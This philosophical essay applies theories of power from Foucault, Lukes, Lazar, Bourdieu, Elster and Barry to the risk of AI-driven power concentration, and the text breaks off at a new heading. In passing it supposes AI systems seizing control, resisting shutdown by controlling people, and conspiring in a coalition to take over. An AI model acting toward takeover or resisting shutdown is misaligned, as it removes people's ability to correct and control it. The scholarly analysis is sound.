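# Can power concentrate without anyone coordinating it? Social theory and the risk from advanced AI

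## What does it mean to call power action upon action?

People who study advanced AI fear that it could leave a small number of people, organisations or AI systems able to decide most of what happens to everyone else. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three routes to a world in which a few people make all the important decisions: they seize institutions with the help of AI, they grow rich enough to bypass those institutions, or most people lose the ability to understand what is going on and to act together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly describes coups with automated armies and an economic route, in which labour earns a shrinking share of income and the owners of capital and land collect most of the gains from growth.

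In most accounts of how AI could concentrate power, someone plans it. A general turns an automated army on the government, a company's leaders build secret loyalties into the models they sell, or an AI system pursues its own aims and takes control when it can. But power could also concentrate through markets without anyone wanting it to. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) describes investors who, seeking only a return, find that they earn the most by pooling capital and letting a few people or AI agents make the decisions. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* suggests that powerful actors may deliberately weaken the informal checks on power, or that the checks may fail because of races between competitors and bad luck about which technology arrives first. Whether power can concentrate without anyone planning it depends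 partly on evidence and partly on what power is, which philosophers and social theorists have long debated.

### Power as a possession and power as a relation

The political theorist Iris Marion Young thought power is a relation that exists only while people act, although people usually talk about it as a thing someone can have, lose or share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) sets out her reasons. Someone who pictures a stock of power will look at pairs of people, one with more and one with less, and will miss the institutions that put them in those positions. A judge's power over a defendant, for example, consists largely of what bailiffs, police and prison staff will do once the judge has ruled, and if they all stopped, the judge would have no such power to hand over.

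Theorists also distinguish *power over* other people from *power to*, which is the ability to do things. The German sociologist Max Weber defined power in the first sense, as the probability that an actor can carry out his own will despite resistance. So did the American political scientist Robert Dahl, for whom A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt used the second sense. Hobbes equated power with a person's present means to some future good, and Arendt with the human ability to act in concert. A village that digs itself a well gains power to do things without anyone in it necessarily gaining power over anyone.

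Theorists disagree about whether "power to" and "power over" are two concepts or one. Pansardi, in *Power to and power over* (2012), argues that they are two aspects of the same social facts, since what a person can do also depends on relations with others. Abizadeh, in *The Grammar of Social Power* (2023), defines an agent's social power as a relation between the agent and outcomes, and denies that all social power can be reduced to power over others.

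The distinction between "power to" and "power over" matters for arguments about AI. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales finds that one quick argument equivocates on "power": AI systems will gain power, whoever gains power takes it from someone else, so humans will lose power. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to gain power is that money, technology and the like help with almost any goal, but these give "power to". A researcher who cures cancer and gets rich from the cure gains this kind of power, and her patients gain some too. Even power over others doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who directs the players with their consent and for their benefit. Only illegitimate power over someone necessarily disempowers that person. The argument that capable AI systems will leave humans powerless therefore needs a further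 step, for instance that the systems will control people to use their labour or to keep them from shutting the systems down.

### Foucault's definition

Michel Foucault (1926–1984) was a French historian and philosopher. His books were mostly histories of the medical and social sciences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* (2003). In 1982 he wrote a brief account of power as an afterword to a book about his own work. *The Subject and Power* (Foucault 1983) describes power as "an action upon an action", meaning that it acts on what other people do or might do, rather than directly on them.

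Foucault begins by asking how people exercise power before asking what power is, because he suspects that there is no such thing as Power with a capital letter that someone could own. In his account, power exists only when some people's actions modify other people's. To exercise power is to shape the conditions in which someone else acts, by tempting them, by making one course easier and another harder, or, in the extreme case, by forbidding. He calls this government, in the wide sixteenth-century sense in which one could govern children, a family or the sick as well as a state.

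Several things that look like power fall outside the definition, although Foucault thinks they nearly always come mixed up with it:

- Capacity is what a person can do to things, with the body or with tools. Someone who can fell a tree has a capacity.
- Communication passes on information through language or other signs. It may change what people do, but that effect is something over and above the message.
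- Violence acts on bodies and things. It forces or breaks them, and the only response it leaves is passivity.
- Consent may support a power relation, and may even be a condition for its survival, but a power relation is not in itself an agreement.

Foucault also holds that one can exercise power only over free subjects, by which he means people who have several possible ways of behaving. He describes a slave in chains as being under physical constraint, not in a power relation. By the same reasoning, a slave who could run but stays because of what the master would do to his family is in a power relation. Power therefore depends on people's freedom to act otherwise, which also means that they might always resist it. Foucault reserves the word *domination* for power relations that have become so fixed through long confrontation that the people subject to them have little room to reverse them.

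On this account, if an AI system, or a person with an army of AI systems, killed everyone else or left them physically unable to do anything, that would end the power relation rather than being an extreme case of one. Foucault says of struggles in general that once one side has reduced the other to total impotence, victory has replaced the exercise of power. His account is useful for the long period before that, when people could still act otherwise but mostly don't.

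### A head teacher and a notice board

Foucault's own example is a school, where lessons, orders, marks, surveillance, rewards and punishments all fit together. In a smaller, invented case, a head teacher pins up each class's average exam mark every month because she wants pupils to revise more, and many of them do. This is power in Foucault's sense because she has changed what pupils are likely to do with their evenings without physically forcing them. They could refuse, and a few do. If she had locked them in until nine at night, she would have used physical constraint. The posted marks themselves are communication, since a visitor can learn something from them without doing anything differently.

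She also changes things she never thought about. Teachers drop topics that the exam leaves out. Parents who can afford it hire the one good maths tutor in town, who soon has a waiting list. The tutor now decides which children get help, and she can raise her fees. Families arrange their week around her free hours. Nobody gave the tutor this position, and she did not campaign for it. The head teacher may never have heard of her, and each parent only wanted a better mark.

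On Weber's definition, it is hard to see how the head teacher's accidental effect on the families in the tutor's queue could count as power, because she did not will it. Foucault leaves more room to count such effects. He describes the ways of acting that he calls government as "more or less considered or calculated", and he speaks loosely of actions that induce others and follow from one another. People in his account still have aims, and he lists their objectives, such as keeping privileges or accumulating profits, among the things an analyst has to establish. But their actions also have effects beyond the ones they planned.

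We can call a relation a *power relation*, then, when one party's actions change what another party, who could act otherwise, is likely or able to do. This definition doesn't require intention. Its drawback is that power relations are then everywhere, which Foucault accepts when he writes that a society without them can only be an abstraction. So it is unsurprising that AI plays some part in power relations. It is harder to determine how strong those relations are, how much of life they cover and whether people can reverse them.

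### Can an AI system be one of the parties?

One view is that an AI system cannot hold power itself and is only a capacity that somebody uses, like a lorry or a set of keys. The social theorist Steven Lukes, author of *Power: A Radical View* (1974), takes this view in a 2025 preface published by Circus Bazaar. He writes that in social life we attribute power to individual or collective agents, not to structures, machines or algorithms, and we hold the powerful responsible for what they do with it. He adds that AI models lack independent moral judgement, and he draws on an argument that large models are a cultural technology, a new means of organising human information, as print and libraries were. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the compatible point that surveillance, prediction and persuasion by AI can extend the influence of whoever controls the systems, even if the systems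 never act independently.

AI can do harm even though it is a tool, and in one respect being a tool makes it more worrying. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) starts from Weber's observation that a formal right to command doesn't guarantee obedience. Human organisations always have a gap between the two. The paper argues that an AI agent has no comparable tendency to open one, so the decisive position moves to whoever designs and configures the agent. The paper uses Weber's terms, but Foucault's also fit well. A manager who replaces fifty clerks with fifty obedient software agents no longer has to govern people who could act otherwise. The manager now has a capacity instead, and has lost a power relation that used to limit what they could do. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that large undertakings of that kind have so far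 depended on convincing the workforce that the work is at least acceptable. It is a strong empirical claim that agents will comply so dependably, and where they don't, they look less like tools.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, gives a different answer in *Automatic Authorities* (2024). He applies that name to automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by substantially determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. During the COVID-19 pandemic, search engines had to rank some sources of health advice above others, and no neutral ranking existed. Public agencies and companies use algorithms to help allocate visas, housing and loans. A lender can write a car lease as a "smart contract" that disables the car as soon as the borrower misses a payment. Debt collection used to be unreliable, which gave borrowers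 some leeway.

*AI Literacy* (2026) takes the point about knowledge further using Foucault's idea of power-knowledge, which holds that systems of knowledge also determine what people can say and who may say it with authority. It argues that all knowledge systems select and that selection is always a form of power, so language models are a new apparatus of power. Dictionaries and school syllabuses select too, so the argument shows that AI belongs in a discussion of power without showing that AI makes much difference.

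Lazar captures the difference better because he measures power. Its degree is how substantial and robust the effects on a person can be. Its scope is how much of that person's life they reach. Its concentration, in his usage, is how many people one party has power over. Automation can raise all three, since penalties become more certain, more decisions run through the system, and a single change to a feed algorithm reaches millions or even billions of people. At that scale, even a tiny degree of power may matter. In an evenly divided electorate, for example, someone who can sway each voter by a fraction of a per cent can have a large overall effect.

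In most of Lazar's cases, the power belongs to the people who design or deploy the system. He regards a system that only applies rules someone wrote for it as a tool. But he suggests that a system may itself exercise power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works at a speed and scale that the people who deployed it cannot effectively control. His rough test is that the system can substantially affect someone, that it has the ability to do otherwise, and that no other agent effectively controls it. He thinks ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases. That looks too quick by his own test, because the companies that run these chatbots can retrain, restrict or withdraw them, and Lazar describes how a company can govern its users through the requests its model refuses.

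Lukes's remark about moral judgement does not count against Lazar's test, because a system with no moral sense can still close off a person's options. Lazar also says explicitly that one can have power without being conscious or a moral agent. The concern with responsibility is stronger, but it is a reason to keep blaming people, and people can still be to blame for something they no longer control.

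The boldest answer is that an AI system is itself an actor, able to act on others and be acted on by them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) counts AI as one of four centres of power, alongside the state, enterprises and the people. It argues that AI's power is currently most obvious in shaping what counts as fact and how people interpret the facts. This is a model for policymakers, and including AI as an actor in it doesn't prove that AI is one.

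Foucault's conditions can be checked for AI systems. An AI system acts on the actions of others whenever its output changes what people do. For others to exercise power over it, it would need several ways of behaving open to it, and they would have to influence which one it takes without rebuilding it. Retraining a model is closer to capacity, because it is an operation on a thing, while giving an agent an instruction or offer that it may decline is closer to action upon action. Foucault was not thinking of software, but on this reading AI agents that bargain or argue with one another could stand in power relations, and we could say so without first settling whether they are conscious. This won't satisfy a reader who takes freedom to require a will that can rebel, and Foucault does write of "the recalcitrance of the will".

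This disagreement matters less to the dispute about plotters than one might expect. Lukes restricts who can hold power, but he doesn't imply that they must have planned to get it, and he even allows that power may exist without anyone deliberately exercising it. So power could gather in the hands of a few AI companies without a plan, even if no AI system ever holds any. The disagreement matters more when the worry is that power ends up with the AI systems themselves. Someone who regards them as tools has to describe that outcome as a large-scale accident with machinery, because on this view tools can't hold power.

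### Four ways to end up pulling in the same direction

When the actions of several parties push power the same way, a plot is only one possible explanation. The possibilities form a ladder, from the most organised to the least:

1. *Explicit coordination*: the parties communicate and agree on what each will do. A *conspiracy* is the secret kind. Bales imagines a coalition of AI systems that could easily seize control, and that sign a binding contract to do so and to use it for the goals of every member. He adds that this relies on strong assumptions about what the systems can do and how well they can coordinate.
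2. *Tacit coordination*: the parties adjust to what they expect of one another without communicating or agreeing. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road let software set their prices, and each program keeps its price high because its records predict that the rival will match any cut within the hour. Drivers pay more, and no message has passed between the programs.
3. *Common cause*: the parties act alike because the same thing shaped them, such as shared training or shared incentives, without regard to one another. The company Northpointe makes COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Lazar points out that the company's choice of one understanding of fairness over another carries through thousands of decisions, across jurisdictions that no single person could previously have influenced without going through legislatures and courts. Judges who lean the same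 way because of the same score need never have heard of one another.
4. *Chance alignment*: the interests or actions of separate parties point the same way although neither agreement, mutual expectation nor a common cause made them do so. For an invented case, take a tax office that adopts an audit model after a fraud scandal, a newspaper that replaces its court reporter with a summarising program when he retires, and a legal charity that puts a chatbot on its helpline because its office has flooded. The three systems come from different makers. A taxpayer who wants to contest a bill now has a harder time at every turn.

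Real cases will be hard to assign to a single rung. If the tax office, the newspaper and the charity all turned out to have suffered the same budget cut, their alignment would have a common cause after all. Chance alignment is hard to establish because someone must first look for the other explanations and fail to find them. Bales raises the possibility that many AI systems with narrow goals might together deprive humanity of its influence over civilisation without aiming to. That case could belong on either of the two lowest rungs, depending on whether the systems had anything relevant in common.

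A common cause can also be someone's deliberate choice. Northpointe chose its understanding of fairness, even though the courts did not coordinate with one another. If a company tuned such a score for its own ends, it would be plotting, and the judges would be carrying out its plan without knowing it. The ladder therefore sorts the relations among the parties who act alike, and leaves open what whoever supplied the common cause may have intended. In the Circus Bazaar preface, Lukes concedes that the search for hidden power can lead to unsupported claims of responsibility and, at the extreme, to conspiracy theories. The opposite mistake is to conclude that there is nothing to explain because nobody met to coordinate.

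### What counts as concentration

Young's criticism makes "concentration" an awkward word, because it suggests a substance that collects somewhere. In relational terms, *concentration of power* is a state in which few parties shape most outcomes that matter and the rest can no longer change this. A popular weather forecaster does not meet this definition. The forecaster shapes what millions of people do on a Saturday, but they can switch to another forecaster, and their Saturday plans are only some of the outcomes that matter. People can still make choices when power is concentrated. Sellers on a dominant online marketplace can set their prices, rewrite their adverts or close their shops. Because they could act otherwise, they stand in a power relation with the company that runs the marketplace. But they may be unable, individually or together, to change the rules they sell under.

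Other writers define concentration differently. 80,000 Hours has a stricter end state in mind, in which a small number of people make all of the important decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* uses the word more loosely and warns that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, because one would also have to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Including the failure of correction in the definition addresses part of that warning, but whether the result is harmful remains a separate question.

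Market figures measure something narrower than action upon action. A study of the AI supply chain, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), puts all the layers on one index and finds that concentration rises upstream, away from the models that attract most of the attention. An index like this measures how far a few sellers dominate a layer, but not what else those sellers can make their customers do or whether a legislature could break them up next year.

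Young would have had a deeper objection. She argued that domination and oppression tightly define social relations in industrial societies such as the United States, even though power there is widely dispersed. If she is right, people could lose control over their lives without any small group gaining it. The taxpayer in the invented case is a minor example, since she has less room to act than before and it is hard to name anyone who has profited. A definition built around a few parties leaves out such losses, which would need a separate description.

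Lazar gives a real example near the boundary. During the pandemic, contact-tracing apps could work well on most smartphones only through a protocol that Google and Apple had developed together. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not feed into manual contact tracing. Lazar thinks democracies' public health authorities should have made that choice. For a time, two companies coordinated explicitly and openly to decide something that mattered to whole countries. But this was one decision in one field, and the countries kept their legislatures. Concentration would mean that most important decisions were made this way, and that no legislature or public could take them back any longer.

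## How can there be a strategy that nobody devised?

Nobody planned the hold that the tutor in the invented town gained over families. In *The History of Sexuality*, Foucault made the much larger claim that a whole society can follow what looks like a strategy, with clear aims, without anyone having drawn it up. The argument takes up a few pages of the chapter "Method" in the first volume, published in French in 1976.

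### Local aims and the overall pattern

Foucault begins his account of power with the unequal relations inside workplaces, families and small groups, whereas most political theory begins with the state, the law or a ruling class and works downwards to see how far its control reaches. He calls the state and the law "terminal forms" of power. The smaller relations don't all copy a single division between rulers and ruled. A father, for instance, did not represent the king in the home. Foucault thinks the family was useful to campaigns about the birth rate, and to doctors who wanted to treat sex as a medical matter, because it worked differently from other institutions.

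Foucault then describes power relations as "both intentional and nonsubjective". They are intentional because people who exercise power have aims, often explicit and sometimes cynical. They are nonsubjective because no individual or group chose the pattern their combined efforts form. He tells the reader not to look for a headquarters. The people who govern, those who control the state apparatus and those who make the biggest economic decisions all have plans, but none of them directs the whole network.

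Separate tactics become a strategy when they connect. One tactic prompts another, or spreads, or turns out to depend on something that other people did for their own reasons. An observer can then easily see the logic of the whole, although often nobody invented it and few people could have stated it. Foucault adds a "rule of double conditioning": a strategy needs particular local relations to have a wide effect, and a local centre of power cannot function unless it eventually becomes part of a strategy. Strategies plausibly need local support, but it is less clear that every local practice needs a strategy, since many customs seem to survive without serving anything larger.

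The chapter does little to explain why tactics connect. Foucault (1980) gives a better illustration in "The Confession of the Flesh", a conversation published in 1977 and collected in *Power/Knowledge*. He describes how psychiatrists entered the criminal courts in the nineteenth century. They wanted recognition as part of public hygiene, so they needed a danger to fight. They came up with "homicidal mania", a madness that only a doctor could detect and that showed almost no signs until it suddenly led to a monstrous crime. Meanwhile, prison was now supposed to reform criminals, so the courts had to understand them, and magistrates could not make sense of a crime without an intelligible motive. They reluctantly let the psychiatrists in. Each profession solved a problem for the other, and a vast body of theory and law about "degenerates" grew out of the arrangement.

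### Housing the workers of Mulhouse

Catherine Millot, one of the interviewers, asked how a strategy without a subject was conceivable. Foucault answered with the case of factory workers in northern France and in Mulhouse, an industrial town in Alsace. It went roughly like this:

1. From about 1825 to 1830, employers in the first heavy industries tried to stop their workers from moving on. They pressed them to marry, provided housing and built workers' estates. They demanded rent in advance but paid wages only at the end of the month, a form of credit that Foucault, following Marx, compares to slavery. There were savings banks too, and grocers and wine merchants who acted for the bosses.
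2. Around these schemes there grew up a way of talking about philanthropy and the morals of the working class.
3. Institutions and societies spread the experiments and campaigned openly for programmes to make workers more moral.
4. The problems of women's work and children's schooling came on top. Parliament dealt with schooling for the whole country while housing stayed a local matter, and employers' unions and chambers of commerce kept adjusting the arrangements to fit the time and place.

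By the end there was a coherent strategy for turning a drifting workforce into settled families, but Foucault says that one can no longer identify a person who conceived it. He rules out François Guizot and his schools legislation, the writer Charles Dupin and his books, and the employers' unions. He accepts that it was the strategy of the bourgeoisie, and even says that it allowed the bourgeoisie to be the ruling class. But he thinks the class and the strategy produced each other, and denies that the class already existed as a single actor that invented the strategy and forced it on the workers.

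The Mulhouse case supports a weaker conclusion than "nobody planned it", because many of the people involved were making plans. Employers who collected rent a month before they paid wages presumably did so deliberately. Shopkeepers who acted for the bosses had some arrangement with them, and the societies had written programmes. Much of what happened at Mulhouse belongs near the top of the ladder that runs from explicit coordination down to chance alignment. If Foucault is right, nobody planned how the parts fitted together, for example how a national schools law came to support a local employer's housing scheme. But he was speaking in conversation and cited no documents to show that nobody had planned the whole. A historian who found the same few manufacturers running the estates, the charitable societies and the chamber of commerce would have good reason to doubt that claim.

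Another interviewer, Gérard Miller, said that the strategies were too neat and asked whether one should leave room for "the shambles". Foucault agreed, and compared himself to someone explaining a battle, who has to ask why a manoeuvre worked or a line held. But someone who already knows who won will tend to pick out the moves that contributed to the victory and forget the ones that led nowhere. Employers in the 1820s must have tried many things to keep their workers. If we look only at those that later fitted together, they will resemble a strategy whether or not anything drew them together.

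In the interview, Foucault thought that grand strategies could not emerge under the old French monarchy, because power was dispersed among separate islands and the royal administration, though strong, was rigid and left a great deal outside its control. The nineteenth century had a parliament, publishers, great exhibitions and universities, through which local tactics could spread. This contrast makes the account easier to test. If he was right, unplanned strategies should appear mainly where such channels exist and be rare where people cannot see what others are doing.

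### How shifting relations become domination

Foucault says that unequal relations constantly produce states of power, but that these states are local and unstable. A description of who has power and who lacks it covers only one moment in a process. Later, the stronger side may gain more power, the relation may reverse, or both sides may grow stronger. Large-scale domination arises when many local confrontations align and support it, so he tries to explain domination rather than starting from it.

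In a January 1984 interview, Foucault distinguished three levels: open strategic games, in which people try to influence one another; techniques of government, which make that influence more regular; and states of domination. Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, argues that the most coherent reading puts all three on a continuum. A relation moves towards domination as it becomes harder for people to resist, act otherwise or reverse roles. A student has less power than a professor but can ignore advice, contest a mark, lodge a complaint or write a bad review of the teaching. Foucault's example of domination is marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife could be unfaithful, extract money from her husband or refuse him sex, but these tricks never reversed the situation.

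The tactics at Mulhouse could have hardened in this way by overlapping. A single man who lodged where he liked could quit the mill over a bad foreman. Once he had a family in a company house and owed money at a shop that acted for his employer, quitting would put his home and credit at risk as well as his wage. None of these ties had to be strong to keep him at the mill, as long as they all depended on the same job.

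People can also make a power relation harder to change by accepting it as fixed. Freyenhagen argues that Foucault often uses the phrase "effects of domination" for such cases. For example, if tenants don't dispute their rent because nobody has ever won such a dispute, they make it less likely that anyone will win one.

The account should include resistance, both because power as Foucault defines it always leaves some room for resistance and because resistance helps to explain what the powerful do. Foucault says that power relations depend on points of resistance, which serve as adversary, target or support. The Mulhouse employers, for example, would have had less reason to build houses for their workers if the workers had stayed put anyway.

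People can also turn the instruments of power against those who use them. Nineteenth-century psychiatrists wrote extensively about homosexuality as an abnormality, which helped to extend social control over it. But the same writings gave homosexuals a vocabulary for demanding recognition as natural and legitimate. Foucault thinks revolutions become possible when scattered resistances link strategically, somewhat as the state links scattered power relations. He thinks resistance can succeed, but he doesn't promise that it will.

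### On what grounds is domination bad?

In the 1980s the philosophers Nancy Fraser, Jürgen Habermas and Charles Taylor objected that Foucault plainly condemned the practices he described but had given himself no grounds for doing so. If power is everywhere, he needed a reason to call some of it worse than the rest. Freyenhagen finds at least five complaints in their work: Foucault's condemnations contradicted his claim to neutrality; he needed a common measure to tell acceptable power from unacceptable power; he left any alternative standard unstated; pointing out evils could not replace a standard; and whatever standard he used would need a foundation. Taylor called the position incoherent, Fraser found "normative ambiguities" in it, and Habermas saw arbitrary partisanship.

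This point is persuasive in the case of Mulhouse. Some families presumably got better rooms than they would have found themselves, and their children learned to read. A historian who shows only how housing, debt and schooling fitted together has given no reason to object to any of them.

The best reply draws on Foucault's late interviews. In one from 1984, he said that the task was not to do away with games of power but to allow people to play them "with a minimum of domination". In the same interview, which Foucault News (2019) excerpts, he described philosophy as calling domination into question at every level. In another, *Foucault Interview*, he denied being a nihilist who rejected morality and said that he was proposing values. An observer can therefore judge the estates at Mulhouse by whether tenants could refuse the terms, leave without ruin or get the rules changed, and can prefer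 the arrangement that leaves them freer to do so.

Freyenhagen argues that a purely negative aim of this kind is enough to guide action, without a picture of the good society. The aim also isn't an absolute prohibition. On Freyenhagen's reading, Foucault would accept temporarily restraining a man to stop him from committing rape, because that domination would be the lesser evil.

This reply meets the demand for a way to tell better from worse, but it doesn't give the foundation that Habermas asked for. Freyenhagen thinks that asking for a foundation assumes a contested view of what philosophy has to do. That may be so, but someone who values order more than the chance to reverse it will find little here to change their mind. The standard also has to apply to relations between people, not to every rule. The abolition of slavery, for example, ought to be very hard to reverse, because reversing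 it would bring domination back.

### Bourdieu's orchestra without a conductor

None of this explains how people come to act in concert. In *Outline of a Theory of Practice*, which draws on his fieldwork among the Kabyle of Algeria, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu offered a different explanation from Foucault's. People who grow up in similar conditions acquire similar habits of perceiving, judging and acting, which he calls a *habitus*. Their actions then fit together like those of an orchestra playing without a conductor. The essay *Pierre Bourdieu* explains the idea with basketball. A good player knows when to shoot and when to pass, and intuitively senses what the others are doing, because the body as well as the mind remembers countless repetitions.

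Bourdieu borrows the philosopher Leibniz's image of two clocks that always agree. The clocks might influence each other, a workman might keep correcting them, or their maker might have built them so well that they agree without further help. Bourdieu thinks social groups often resemble the well-made clocks, whose agreement has a common cause in the sense used here.

Bourdieu's best material concerns marriage. When the Kabyle talked to anthropologists, they dwelt on prestigious matches, such as a marriage between cousins that showed the unity of a great family or one that sealed an alliance between distant tribes. But most marriages were more ordinary. Women generally arranged them, with little ceremony, between families that had exchanged visits, gifts and brides for generations. Each such marriage maintained the ties that had made it possible. A mother who found her son a wife among people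 she knew helped preserve the village's pattern of alliances, whether or not she intended to.

The same habits can keep people in their place. Bourdieu observed that people's aspirations tend to match their actual chances, even though nobody calculates the odds. They learn early what is "not for the likes of us" and stop wanting what they would not get, so no one has to refuse them. This is close to Freyenhagen's point about people who accept a relation as fixed, and it adds an account of why they accept it.

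Bourdieu and Foucault lead us to look for different evidence. Bourdieu is best at explaining why people from similar backgrounds act alike, and Foucault explains how people with different aims can end up supporting one another. Psychiatrists and magistrates may well have come from similar homes, but Foucault explains their alliance by the different problems they faced. When conditions change suddenly, Bourdieu expects people to keep acting for a while on dispositions that suited the old conditions, which is how he explains conflict between generations. Foucault's examples suggest that people soon find new uses for old practices.

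Critics often complain that Bourdieu turns people into machines that run a programme. Geoffrey Mead agrees that traces of this remain in the theory but thinks Bourdieu meant to avoid it. Bourdieu rejected the idea that behaviour is a mechanical reaction, and he allowed that people may also calculate. A more serious limitation for anyone interested in concentration is that habitus does not by itself explain why the powerful would become fewer or more powerful over time. It explains why people reproduce the positions they already occupy.

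### Elster's objection

In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster criticized Marxist writers who seemed to assume that every institution in capitalist society serves the interests of capitalism and persists because it does so. If an institution plainly hurt capitalists now, these writers could always protect the assumption by saying that the institution helped capitalists in the long run. Elster thought they had lost sight of how a society can generate patterns that destroy it.

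His point is that a benefit does not explain its own cause. Rain benefits umbrella sellers, but umbrella sales do not explain the rain. For an effect to explain the practice that produces it, Elster requires five things of a practice X, an effect Y and a group Z:

1. X produces Y.
2. Y benefits Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend Y.
4. The members of Z do not recognise that X produces Y.
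5. Y keeps X going through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

The last condition causes most of the trouble. At Mulhouse, X is the combination of housing, debt, schooling and moral instruction, Y is a settled workforce, and Z is the employers. It is plausible that X produced Y and that the employers gained. But Foucault explains why the strategy came about by saying that it met an urgent need to control a floating workforce. Many urgent needs go unmet, so the need alone does not explain the strategy. In the interview, Gérard Miller made a similar complaint about the psychiatrists and magistrates. He said that Foucault had replaced the word "interest" with "problem" and "necessity", that little appeared to be gained by the change, and that things remained imprecise.

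Elster applied the same standard to Marx. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he held that Marx's historical thesis makes no sense as an explanation until someone shows precisely how individuals' economic and political choices produce the result.

Foucault had a better answer than the one he gave in the interview. In one of the "Two Lectures" printed in *Power/Knowledge*, he criticised writers who deduced everything from the rule of the bourgeoisie. He said one could argue that capitalism needed people's bodies for production and therefore repressed children's sexuality as a waste of energy. But one could argue just as well that capitalism needed as many workers as possible and therefore should have encouraged it. The premise supports opposite conclusions and so explains neither, an objection Elster could have made himself.

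Foucault proposed starting with the local practice and its own history. Families and doctors began to watch over children's sexuality, and others began to confine the insane, for reasons that had nothing to do with capitalism as a whole. At some point these methods of control turned out to be politically useful or profitable, and larger institutions, including the state, "colonised and maintained" them. He says the bourgeoisie was only ever interested in the procedures for dealing with the mad, not in the mad themselves.

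This separates why a practice began from why it lasted. It is roughly a feedback loop, in which a practice brings a benefit, somebody notices, and they keep the practice going. The prison is Foucault's clearest example. It was meant to deal with crime, but it also gathered offenders together and turned them into a closed, professional criminal milieu, an effect he describes as entirely unforeseen. From about the 1830s, other people found uses for that milieu, such as profiting from organised prostitution.

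The outline still lacks a step. To show that the benefit helped to maintain the prison, Foucault would have to show that the people who profited, or others acting for their sake, did something to keep prisons open. Otherwise those people merely made use of a by-product, and their benefit does not explain why prisons stayed open.

If the missing step is that somebody noticed the benefit and acted on it, Elster's fourth condition fails, and the explanation is no longer functional in his sense. This isn't a problem for Foucault, who always said that the tactics were intentional. "Strategy without a strategist" then means that many people with limited aims each kept the arrangements that suited them, and that those that suited several people at once lasted longest. This reading is less mysterious than Foucault's language suggests, and easier to believe.

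The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended functional explanation in a different way. He argued that we can have evidence that a practice exists because of its effects before we know the mechanism, for example if the practice regularly appears wherever it would have those effects. That is fair, but establishing such a regularity requires many cases, more than one town and a region. A defender of Foucault would have to compare industrial towns and find company housing mainly in those that were short of settled labour.

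Bourdieu has a better answer than the Marxists Elster attacked, because he names a mechanism. People learn their habits in childhood under particular conditions, and their habits then help to recreate those conditions. Researchers can test whether the learning is as strong and lasting as he supposes.

A defender of unplanned strategy therefore has to describe a mechanism by saying who acts, what they respond to, and how their response strengthens the pattern. There are at least three candidates for Mulhouse. Mill owners may have copied neighbours whose workers stayed longer, in which case their letters should mention visits to other estates. Mills that could not keep their workers may have closed, in which case the bankruptcies should fall mostly on firms without housing. Or the owners may have compared results in their association and agreed to lobby Parliament. The minutes would show this,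 but then the owners would have devised the strategy themselves.

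## If interests merely happen to line up, is that power or luck?

Suppose some mill owners in Mulhouse did nothing to keep their workers in town. Doctors wanted sober families and Parliament wanted children in school, each for their own reasons, and as a result these owners ended up with a settled workforce. The owners clearly benefited, but it is less clear that they had any power. The British political philosopher Brian Barry wrote about such cases in his 1980 article "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?".

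### Barry's sum

Barry separated two ways of getting what you want. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definitions. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability. Added together they give success, the overall probability of getting what you want:

success = decisiveness + luck

A tenant wants her landlord to repair the lift. The family upstairs complains every day, so she has a 70% chance of a repair this month even if she keeps quiet. If she writes a letter, the chance rises to 80%. Her luck is 0.7, her decisiveness 0.1 and her success 0.8.

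Barry defines power as the ability to overcome resistance, whether or not anyone resists. The more opposition an actor could overcome, the more power he has. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get its way more often, but this makes it luckier, not more powerful. It would lose this advantage if the United States started to want something different.

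The political scientist Keith Dowding built on this. He measures an actor's power by holding everything in the actual world fixed except other people's preferences, varying those in every possible way, and asking how likely the actor is to get what he wants if he acts. Changes in other people's preferences affect an actor's luck and decisiveness but not his power.

### Three voters

In voting theory, a voter is decisive if she could have changed the outcome by voting differently while everyone else voted as they did (*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, 2022). The Penrose-Banzhaf measure, a standard measure of voting power, is the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes in which she is decisive. We can read that share as the probability that she is decisive if every voter is equally likely to vote yes or no and the votes are independent.

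Suppose A, B and C decide by majority under those assumptions. B and C can vote yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no, each with probability 1/4. In the two mixed cases A's vote decides the outcome, so she is decisive with probability 1/2. She loses only when B and C both vote against her, which has probability 1/4, so she succeeds with probability 3/4. Her luck is the difference of 1/4, the probability that B and C both agree with her and would have won however she voted.

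Barry's wording also allows a different division of the 3/4. If "without trying" means that A stays at home and a coin breaks any tie, she gets what she wants half the time, and voting adds the other quarter. The figures below use the voting theorists' sense, in which decisiveness is the probability that a party's own choice changes the outcome.

Now suppose A and B always vote alike, although they have never agreed to. Together they are a majority, so both always succeed. C is never decisive and gets what he wants only when he happens to side with them, which is half the time. He still has one vote, the rule is the same, and nobody has acted against him.

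Barry's sum gives the strange result that A's whole gain in success is luck. Her success has risen from 3/4 to 1, but her decisiveness is still 1/2, because switching her vote alone would change the outcome only when C had voted against her and B, which is half the time. As a pair, however, A and B are decisive every time, since the outcome would change if they both switched their votes. Whether the pair has any power therefore depends on whether anything could move both votes together.

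### Eleven voters in a hundred and one

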